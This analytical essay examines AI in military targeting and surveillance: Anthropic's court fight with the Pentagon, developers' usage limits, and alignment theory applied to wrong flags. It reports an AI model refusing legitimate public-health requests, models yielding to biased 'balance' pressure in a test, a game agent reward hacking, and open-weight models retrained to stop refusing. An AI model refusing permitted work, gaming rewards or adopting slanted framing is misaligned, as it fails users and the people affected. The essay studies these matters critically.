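On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, that the court would probably grant the rehearing. At the start of December, the exclusion under the 2018 law was still in force, and Lin's ruling against the wider measures also stood. Other parts of the government had meanwhile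 moved closer to the company. News reports cited in Lin's order indicated that the NSA had begun deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, in the spring.

Anthropic obtained two rulings on the substance of its complaint within seven months of suing, whereas no American court ever decided whether Kareem or Ahmad Zaidan belonged on a list. In April, the appeals court refused to suspend the exclusion after weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. That comparison did not include people whom the military might wrongly target with Claude's help.

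### Whom the two restrictions would protect

Even if the Pentagon had accepted both of Anthropic's restrictions, they would not have covered most of the uses that led to wrong flags in the cases above:

| Use of AI | Would the restrictions forbid it? |
|---|---|
| Scoring 55 million phones in Pakistan | No, the surveillance limit covers only Americans |
| Preparing a strike from an outdated database, with officers approving it | No, people make the decision |
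| Listing suspects whom an officer approves in 20 seconds each | Probably not, for the same reason |
| Choosing and attacking people without any human decision | Yes |
| Scoring Americans' phone records in bulk | Yes |

Amodei's argument about reliability applies to more cases than the restriction based on it covers. If a model is too unreliable to choose targets alone, a 20-second check by an officer adds very little. Whether a weapon counts as autonomous therefore depends on how much checking the reviewer does, which the developer is unlikely to know.

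The limit on surveillance protects people who can already vote and go to court in the United States. Microsoft's rule covers more people, because Smith said the company applied its ban on mass surveillance of civilians in every country. But it bans only mass surveillance, so an army could comply with it and still use Azure to rank a few hundred named suspects badly.

### What developers tell their models to do

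Developers also publish documents describing how their models should behave when a customer's instructions would hurt somebody else.

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution relies mostly on Claude's judgement. Claude should normally follow a business customer's reasonable instructions without asking for reasons, as an employee would, but it should weigh how likely, severe and widespread any harm to outsiders would be. A few prohibitions are absolute, including one on helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate military, economic or social control. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether it was gained fairly and whether courts, elections and a free press can check it. When Claude objects to a task, it should decline openly rather than quietly do the work badly.

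Anthropic's constitution for its AI models is unusually relevant when nobody can hold the deployer to account, but Anthropic wrote it for its general-access models and acknowledged that some specialised models do not fully fit it. The Pentagon uses a dedicated version of Claude called Claude Gov, and outsiders cannot tell how closely its training follows the published text.

OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on ranked rules. OpenAI's rules come first, then those of the business using the model, then the user's, so customers cannot override OpenAI's prohibitions. Since September 2025, the document has committed the company to keeping its models from facilitating war crimes, persecution or mass surveillance, wherever it deploys them. Separate usage policies cover what customers may do. The October 2025 version bars police from using OpenAI's services for real-time biometric identification in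 public places, and bars anyone from using them to predict that a person will commit a crime based on profiling alone. It also requires human review of automated high-stakes decisions in policing, migration and national security.

Those rules would forbid much of what the Xinjiang platform does, and probably face matching at Myanmar's checkpoints too. But OpenAI can approve uses by national security customers that would otherwise break its policies. It can also rewrite the policies, as it did in January 2024 when it removed a general ban on military use. OpenAI and the Pentagon announced a deal on the day Trump cut Anthropic off. Amodei dismissed the deal's safeguards as "safety theater" in a leaked memo, and later apologised for the tone. He runs a competitor, so his criticism is weak evidence about the deal.

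THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) describes a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September, for Microsoft's own models. The code ranks human control above completing a task, so a model must accept being shut down and must fail at a task rather than evade its rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned a revised version for 2027. These rules address models that escape their operators' control, but they don't protect people when the operators themselves do harm, as when an officer uses a watchlist to find striking teachers.

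### Why the limits are hard to enforce

Anthropic won part of its case by showing that it had little power to interfere with the Pentagon's use of Claude, which undermined the claim that it might sabotage an operation. The company cannot see the prompts that military staff give Claude. Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the safeguard cannot block an answer. Once a model is running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic cannot alter it or switch it off. This also means that the two restrictions relied on the Pentagon to comply, and that Anthropic would probably learn of a breach only from a leak, as Microsoft did.

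Behaviour trained into a model still works on a classified network, where the developer cannot see how the model is used. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the majority's observation that Claude had more than once declined tasks that government users wanted done. Lin's order describes an incident in which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial model, which refused some legitimate requests. Those refusals were a kind of false positive. Anthropic helped to fix the problem, and the order does not indicate that the agency was dissatisfied.

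A model that refuses too little is harder to notice than one that refuses too much. A model will probably refuse to help kill journalists, but sorting a table of phone records by similarity to seven examples is ordinary data analysis, and the table may not show that the top rows will go to a targeting cell. A deployer can also divide a job among several models or staff so that no single request looks harmful.

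Developers lose even these weak controls when they release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A user can retrain the model until it stops refusing requests, and the developer can't cut off access. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to China's army had adapted Meta's open-weight Llama model for military intelligence, although Meta's terms prohibited military use. Meta called the use unauthorised but could not stop it.

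Competition weakens the terms further. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors, and Unit 8200 reportedly had another cloud provider in mind before Microsoft acted. A restriction therefore mostly delays a determined customer, unless the product is much better than the alternatives or every supplier refuses. The delay can still matter. Moving an archive of phone calls takes days, but replacing a model built into classified systems takes longer, and the Pentagon allowed itself up to 180 days to remove Claude.

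Many of the systems that flag people have no way to detect what their output is for or to block a particular use. Examples are SKYNET's random forest and a program that looks up identity numbers at a checkpoint in Myanmar. Any limit on such tools has to come from the contract or from the people involved, and often there is no independent developer to write the contract. The NSA built SKYNET itself, and a subsidiary of a state-owned company built the Xinjiang platform.

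### Should a company overrule an elected government?

The appeals court's majority took the opposing view that "it is the President and the Secretary of War" who must balance the risks. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. A supplier that is allowed to refuse to help with surveillance for good reasons could also refuse to help a government whose tax policy it dislikes. Thayer (2026), writing for the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, adds the practical objection that an army cannot plan around a tool it depends on if the vendor keeps control over lawful uses.

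The practical objection is a good reason to choose another supplier, and Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon could do so. Amodei repeatedly offered to help with the switch and promised to keep supplying Claude at nominal cost in the meantime. A company that declines to sell something has not overruled the government as long as the government can buy it elsewhere. If every capable developer imposed the same limit, the limit would work, because the government could not buy the tool at all. But a handful of executives would then have settled a question of defence policy, so the democratic objection is strongest in that case.

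The argument that deployers answer to voters has little force where the deployer is unelected. Myanmar's army organised elections after its coup, during a civil war, and they do little to support a claim that voters chose its watchlist. Allowing "all lawful uses" also does not constrain a deployer that writes the law. Giving money to the resistance is a crime in Myanmar, so using AI to find and arrest donors would be lawful.

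Elected governments that act on foreigners are a harder case, since Somalis cannot vote out an American administration that bombs the wrong people. Every foreign policy affects people who have no vote, and the laws of war exist to protect them, but those laws did little for the families in El Buur or Minab. Somalis did not elect Anthropic either, so it seems that a developer cannot claim to speak for the people its customer flags. It can decline to take part in harming them, as a worker or a citizen can. That justifies openly withholding a product, but not making the secret changes to its behavior in the field that Michael feared.

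Refusing to supply a model to an army can also lead to deaths. A better model might catch an outdated target entry before a strike, and without it the army is left with whatever else it can get.

A developer's incentives mostly favour accepting military and police customers' terms. Anthropic told the court that the government's full set of measures against it could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". If Anthropic had accepted the Pentagon's terms and Claude had then helped to flag the wrong man in Somalia, his family would have had no realistic way to get compensation from the company.

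## What following the deployer's intent means when few can hold the deployer to account

AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people give them, usually starts from the wishes of whoever runs the system. *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, defines an AI as aligned with an operator, H, if it is "trying to do what H wants it to do". A developer that restricts its military customers departs from this starting point.

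This definition concerns motive, not accuracy. In Christiano's example, an assistant who buys apples for someone who prefers oranges is still aligned, because the assistant was trying to please. By the same reasoning, a system could wrongly flag thousands of people and still be aligned with the army that runs it. Christiano did not offer the definition as a full account of good behaviour, and it deliberately sets aside the problem of working out what the right thing is. Christiano also warned that "what H wants" is even harder to define than "trying".

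The definition also fits some systems badly. SKYNET's random forest and Myanmar's number searches don't try to do anything, so we can only ask whether people built and set them up to do what the deployer wanted. The definition applies more literally to language models that work as agents, carrying out tasks on a computer by themselves.

### Four meanings of intent

An army or police force is not one person with one wish. "The deployer's intent" can mean at least four things:

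- the instruction, which is what someone told the developers or the system to do, such as ranking phones by their resemblance to couriers' phones
- the stated purpose, which is what the deployer says the system is for
- the error rate the deployer accepts, which shows in what it goes on doing when it knows, or could easily find out, how many flags are wrong
- the mandate, which is what the law allows and requires the deployer to do.

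*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) draws similar distinctions, mainly for one person directing one AI system. It separates instructions, intentions, revealed preferences (what people's choices show they want), ideal preferences, interests and values. The first three correspond roughly to the first three meanings above. The mandate differs because it doesn't depend on what the deployer wants.

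Instructions are the least reliable guide to the deployer's intent. Gabriel cites an AI agent that was trained to maximise its score in the racing game CoastRunners and went round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. A superior's demand for more targets each day has the same flaw, because staff can meet it by lowering the detection threshold.

Where accountability works, the four meanings of the deployer's intent are fairly similar. A judge or auditor can compare a police force's errors with its stated purpose and legal powers, and require changes. Without that pressure, a deployer can spend years accepting errors that contradict its stated purpose.

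### Two wrong flags in Gaza

Going by Israeli intelligence officers' descriptions, the Lavender system might have marked both a man who had been given a militant's old phone and a man who worked for Gaza's civil defence.

| Meaning of intent | Man with the old phone | Civil defence worker |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction: mark people who resemble the militants in the training data | Followed, because his phone's history resembles theirs | Followed, because the training team had labelled such workers as militants |
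| Stated purpose: help analysts identify members of armed groups | Failure | Failure |
| Accepted error rate: about 10% | Within it | Perhaps not even counted as an error |
| Mandate: attack only lawful targets, after every feasible check | Probably breached if a 20-second check led to a strike | Probably breached, since rescuers are generally civilians |

The civil defence worker's flag was a failure if intent means the stated purpose, but it was consistent with the training data. The man with the phone is a harder case. The army presumably did not want to kill him and would have preferred a list without him if that had required no extra effort. It would have taken perhaps 20 minutes of an analyst's time, which, by the officers' account, the army chose not to spend. Philosophers disagree about whether accepting a harm amounts to intending it. Either way, a commander could truthfully say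 that nobody meant to kill this man, even though the system was working as the army had decided to run it.

The Israeli military says that an analyst examines every target independently. If so, the accepted error rate was presumably much lower, and both flags met the instruction but failed every other standard.

### Would an aligned system ask?

An AI system that understood its instructions and their purpose could notice when the two conflict. Christiano's ideal assistant would then decide whether to ask based on how important the decision is, how unsure it is and how annoying the question would be. For example, it might well ask before treating ambulance crews as militants.

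Language models don't do this reliably. In *Can AI Make Conflicts Worse?*, Kryshtal (2026) tested nine configurations of models from four companies, each in 90 conversations based on real conflicts. In one conversation, a user preparing a needs assessment for a medical charity in Myanmar's Rakhine State used an ethnic slur for the Rohingya and presented Rohingya identity as a false claim. Grok 4 adopted the government's framing, although the purpose was to provide health care impartially. When users pressed for "balance" about atrocities for which courts had already assigned responsibility, five of the nine configurations failed at least 80% of the time.

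Claude Sonnet 4 scored all the answers, including those from two of the nine configurations that were versions of the same model, and each configuration had only about 15 "balance" conversations. The tests covered advice and writing, not threat detection, and newer models may do better. Claude Sonnet 4 with extended thinking failed only 7% of the "balance" conversations, which suggests that a model can learn to resist such pressure. This result is weaker evidence, however, because the same model scored the answers.

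### When the deployer pays only part of the cost

The threshold rule introduced at the start assumes that whoever sets the threshold bears both kinds of cost. Suppose instead that only a fraction k of the cost of a wrong flag reaches the deployer, through damages, lost votes, dismissed officers or troubled consciences. The person flagged bears the rest. For someone who is a threat with probability p, flagging now costs the deployer (1 − p) × kC_FP on average, while leaving the person alone still costs it p × C_FN. The deployer flags when

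(1 − p) × kC_FP < p × C_FN

which gives

p > kC_FP / (kC_FP + C_FN)

If a wrong flag does nine times as much harm as a miss (C_FP = 9 and C_FN = 1), the threshold falls as follows:

| Share of the cost that reaches the deployer (k) | Threshold |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 0 | 0 |

If a person has an even chance of being a threat, flagging them costs 4.5 on average and leaving them alone costs 0.5, counting everyone's costs. At k = 0.1, the deployer counts only 0.45 of the 4.5, so it flags them. This saves 0.05 by the deployer's count but raises the total cost by 4.

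Korinek and Balwit, who write on the economics and governance of AI, distinguish between direct alignment, in which a system does what its operator wants, and social alignment, which also takes into account the harm it does to others. A detector set at 0.47 in this example is directly aligned but socially badly misaligned.

A low threshold doesn't by itself prove that a deployer is escaping the cost of its errors. The odds at the threshold, p / (1 − p), equal k × C_FP / C_FN, where k is the share of the cost of a wrong flag that the deployer bears. An outsider who learned the threshold could calculate only this product. An agency that flags people at a probability of 10% may believe that a miss is nine times as bad as a wrong flag and bear the full cost of its wrong flags, or it may believe that a wrong flag is nine times as bad as a miss but bear only 1/81 of that cost.

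### Equal scores, unequal errors

The value of k can differ between communities because a government may depend on one region's votes but not another's, or one group may have lawyers and newspapers that another lacks. For instance, the centre behind the Pentagon's biometric watchlist regularly rechecks its information on Americans but apparently not on Afghans.

Suppose two communities of 1,000 people have identical scores, and that the scores are right in both. (The number of threats is unrealistically high, to keep the arithmetic simple.)

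| Score | People | Real threats | Harmless people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 40 | 38 | 2 |
| 0.60 | 60 | 36 | 24 |
| 0.01 | 900 | 9 | 891 |

The deployer bears the full cost of wrong flags in community A and a tenth of it in community B:

| | A (k = 1) | B (k = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| People flagged | 40 | 100 |
| Harmless people flagged | 2 | 26 |
| False positive rate | 0.2% | 2.8% |
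| Share of flags that are wrong | 5% | 26% |
| Threats missed | 45 | 9 |
| Total cost to everyone | 63 | 243 |

Harmless people in B are 13 times as likely to be flagged as those in the other community, although the two communities behave identically and the software scores them the same way. An auditor who tested only the scores would find no bias, because in both communities 60% of the people who score 0.60 are threats. To find the disparity, the auditor would need to know the thresholds.

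### Where the rule fails

The rule's assumption that the deployer bears the whole cost of a miss may also be false. If it bears only a fraction m of that cost, the threshold becomes kC_FP / (kC_FP + mC_FN). When k and m are both 0.1, they cancel out and the threshold returns to 0.90. A foreign army may be affected by every attack on its own soldiers but hardly at all by a bomb in a local market. Local people could then face too many wrong arrests in the search for people who attack the army, and too little protection from people who attack the market.

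Wrong arrests can also create enemies. If each wrong flag leads on average to r new threats that the detector misses, the deployer's own cost of a wrong flag rises to kC_FP + rC_FN. In the example with k = 0.1, an r of 0.5 raises the threshold from 0.47 to 0.58. But each wrong flag would have to create 8.1 new threats to bring the threshold back to 0.90, so resentment is unlikely to correct the threshold unless the deployer already bears most of the cost. The deployer must also recognise that the wrong arrests led to the attacks. These may come years later, under another commander, who may conclude instead that the threshold was too high.

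The formula treats the deployer as one decision-maker, but the people who work for it have their own costs. A soldier who takes bribes from the people he stops profits from wrong flags, so his k is negative and no positive threshold will hold him back. Officers under a quota don't weigh costs at all. Conscience raises k, because an officer may refuse an order or describe it to a journalist, as the Lavender officers did. Replacing such officers with software removes that increase.

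### Intent bounded by law

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents should be loyal to the people who direct them, but only within the law. Such an agent would refuse an illegal order, and would not use illegal means to carry out a legal one. An "AI henchman", by contrast, breaks the law whenever the benefit to its principal is worth the risk of getting caught. A henchman working for a government that nobody can sue has almost no reason to obey the law. In the terms used above, it counts the harm to a wrongly flagged person only to the extent, set by k, that its principal bears that harm.

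One of their examples shows how automation could lower k. An American prison warden forges a doctor's note to deny a prisoner medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue the warden, and the state will probably cover the damages. If an AI warden does the same, the prisoner can't sue it, because it is not a "person" under the relevant law. The state is immune and the medical staff were deceived, so nobody has to pay damages.

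O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want governments to test agents before giving them sensitive roles in prisons, policing, intelligence or the armed forces. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) make the same demand in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*. Courts could also annul official decisions made by an agent that breaks the law, and Congress could lift the usual immunities so that victims can sue the federal government. The proposal leaves open which laws an agent must follow and how strictly.

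Unlike a simple classifier, an agent that can read and reason about law could assemble target files and refuse to send one on until somebody had checked a recent satellite image. But it might not judge well. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that many states regard the scope of direct participation in hostilities, which makes a civilian a lawful target, as "undefined and largely undefinable". An agent that read the rules too loosely would endanger civilians, while an overly strict reading could leave soldiers under attack without support.

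The law would also impose duties on the AI agent, without giving it the rights of a person. In the critical evaluation *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) calls this the proposal's central innovation. Some workshop participants feared that these duties would draw attention away from developers. That worry is greater in a fragile state, where the border agency, the software's owner and the foreign donor can already blame one another.

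### When the law is the problem

O'Keefe and colleagues prefer law to a company's moral values partly because law is more legitimate "in a republic". Elected representatives pass it, and independent judges interpret it and can strike it down. None of this is true of Myanmar under its army, where an agent that followed the law perfectly would help find people who had given money to the resistance. Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, writes that earlier commentators saw law as an umpire calling foul on AI systems, a comparison that assumes the law is impartial.

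O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that when the law is unclear, an AI agent might predict how a court would rule. They add that it should not count on judges being bribed or intimidated. In a country where courts convict every human rights defender who comes before them, it is hard to say how a court free of those influences would rule. Many rules that bind governments also never reach a court.

Better compliance can even make a bad law more harmful. Workshop participants discussed how automated enforcement could give force to rarely enforced rules, including some that legislators never meant to be applied so aggressively. People in weak states can often live with harsh laws because officials are too few, or too lenient, to enforce them.

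Still, repressive governments often break their own laws. The detentions in Xinjiang, for example, apparently lacked the approval by a prosecutor or court that China's constitution requires for arrests. An AI agent that insisted on this approval would have blocked the detentions until the government changed the rule or ordered officials to sign. Either step would have left a record, and some officials might have refused. Requiring the agent to follow international law as well would set a stricter minimum standard, but somebody outside the government would then have to decide what that law requires.

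The proposal's largest gap is that most wrong flags are legal. Police can lawfully stop someone on reasonable suspicion and be wrong. A system can comply with every rule about individual stops and still flag harmless people in one community 13 times as often as in another, unless the law also forbids indirect discrimination and somebody enforces it.

### Justifying a flag to the person flagged

In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Iason Gabriel and Geoffrey Keeling reject the operator's intent as the main standard for aligning AI. They argue that it gives too little guidance when a system affects many parties. They also argue that it rests on the wrong kind of justification, because it ignores the need to justify the system to the people it affects. They propose aligning AI with principles that come from fair processes instead.

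*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes a related test, in which the standards for a system must be justifiable to each person affected on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. The man with the militant's old phone could hardly demand that an army at war never make a mistake, since no army could meet that standard. But he could reasonably reject a rule that allowed it to bomb his home after a 20-second check when a much longer one was feasible. An airline passenger would struggle to reject a bag search on the same grounds, because the search is only a minor inconvenience.

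*The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk that draws on the philosopher John Broome, holds that fairness means respecting people's claims in proportion to their strength, and argues for adding randomness to automated decisions. At a checkpoint that can search 50 people a day, always choosing the 50 highest scores means stopping the same lorry drivers every week. A lottery weighted towards higher scores would spread the delays, though it would catch somewhat fewer of the people being sought. Choosing air strike targets by lottery would be monstrous, because nobody should become a target by chance.

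The people concerned may never agree, especially when they are fighting each other. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that parties still have reason to negotiate, at least to avoid the worst outcomes, and that agreeing on rules is far easier than agreeing on how to rank every possible outcome. The Geneva Conventions support this, since states that expected to fight one another accepted common rules of war. Supporters and opponents of an insurgency could probably agree that police should release a man they have mistaken for someone else.

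Developers can't supply the missing process by themselves. In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, Schuster and Kilov (2025) examine three ways of giving AI values (crowdsourcing, training on human feedback and written constitutions) and conclude that none provides political legitimacy where people reasonably disagree. A deployer that wants to ignore the people it flags can also ignore a fair principle, so having one does nothing to raise k. Such a principle is more useful as a standard for auditors and courts, where they exist.

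### Conditions before deployment

Before a deployer switches a system on, a supplier, donor or legislature could instead require it to meet four conditions that would work together.

The deployer would log every flag, with its score, the threshold, the reviewer's decision and the outcome, and count everyone it scanned. An independent auditor would investigate a random sample of the flags. Suppose the auditor checked 400 randomly chosen flags from the 10,089 in the first worked example and found that 396 were for harmless people. That would show that well over 90% of all the flags were wrong. At a day's work per case, the audit would take one investigator less than two years. Comparing several communities would require a separate sample for each.

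People who learned of a flag could appeal to someone with the power to correct the match or remove the entry. Finally, the deployer would deposit compensation money with an outside trustee before the first flag. In the example with k = 0.1, paying 8.1 for each wrong flag would make the deployer bear the full cost of 9 and bring its threshold back to 0.90. If only one victim in five managed to claim, each payment would have to be 40.5 to have the same effect. The trustee could instead charge the deployer 8.1 for every wrong flag estimated from the audit and spend any unclaimed money in the affected district.

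Each condition creates its own problems. A log of suspects is dangerous if left behind, as the capture of biometric devices in Afghanistan showed, so the names should be stored separately and preferably abroad. A deployer that pays for wrong flags has a reason to classify the dead as militants, so it must not judge its own cases. The deployer might also insure itself, which would lower k again unless the premium rose with its error rate. According to the workshop report, such insurance does not seem to have improved security practices in the similar field of cybersecurity. A rich army might also treat the payments as a price for killing people, which is a reason to keep the legal prohibitions alongside them.

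An audit also needs a standard of comparison. The workshop report mentions a proposal to call an AI system's conduct unreasonable if it causes injury more often than the combined rate for all humans and AI systems doing the same work. This standard would test the view of the Lavender officer who trusted the machine more than grieving soldiers, but only if someone had recorded the soldiers' mistakes. Where humans and AI systems all make many mistakes, a system could meet the standard and still injure many people.

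The whole arrangement could exist only on paper. Sania and colleagues call accountability procedures without meaningful enforcement "symbolic safeguards", which a government can exploit or take over. They found that systems run centrally by security and military institutions often escape formal oversight, and that human review can become ineffective when users don't follow the rules. A government that controls its courts can also appoint an auditor who favors it.

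Conditions are harder to fake when they take effect without the deployer's cooperation. For instance, the trustee already holds the money, and a supplier can withhold the next update until it receives the log. Some deployers would refuse such terms, and a supplier could then decline to provide the system. That is probably the right choice when a flag is likely to lead to torture or a missile strike.

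### Sovereignty

Conditions set abroad let outsiders decide how a state protects its people. Rich countries seldom accept such conditions themselves, and a former colony has good reason to resent a foreign auditor in its police headquarters. An army also can't rely on a tool that its supplier may disable during a battle. O'Keefe and colleagues recognise a domestic version of this problem. They ask whether a law-following agent would intrude on presidential authority by refusing to accept the president's interpretation of the law, and they worry that testing requirements could slow a government that needs the technology.

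International law already requires states to review new weapons before using them, including for foreseeable misuse, though each state conducts its own review. A donor that asks for an error audit extends this accepted idea, and it could have a local university or ombudsman do the audit if one is independent enough. Withholding updates is less intrusive than keeping a remote off switch.

The sovereignty objection is strongest when a state screens its own citizens with the support of an elected parliament, and weaker when a junta does the screening. When the United States assigns threat scores to phones in Pakistan or bombs people in Somalia, the deployer is the outsider, so respect for sovereignty is a reason to limit what the deployer may do.

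### The people a detector fails to protect

Limits on detectors can also lead to deaths in the communities the limits are supposed to help. Raising the threshold in community B from 0.47 to 0.90 would spare 24 harmless people and let 36 more threats through. This is an improvement only if a wrong flag is more than 1.5 times as harmful as a miss. If a wrong flag means a night in a police cell and a miss means a car bomb, the wrong flag is plainly less harmful, and the people of B would be better off with the lower threshold, even if the deployer chose it for selfish reasons.

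Nobody can decide how to balance wrong flags against missed attacks without knowing what a wrong flag leads to and how often attacks happen. The people who live in B are harmed by both, so their opinion of the right balance should count for more than a foreign general's or a foreign human rights group's. They could be asked in a survey like the one Bogotá's chamber of commerce runs, if they felt safe enough to answer.

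Logs, audits and appeals don't necessarily require a higher threshold. If a quick appeal reduced the harm of a wrong arrest in B from 9 to 1, the best threshold for everyone would be 0.50 instead of 0.90. The police could keep flagging people who score 0.60 and catch 74 of the 83 threats. The total harm would be 35, compared with 243 without the appeal and 63 with the higher threshold alone. A good remedy therefore lets the police arrest people on weaker evidence without doing more harm overall. Appeals can't do the same for air strikes, because the people killed can't appeal.
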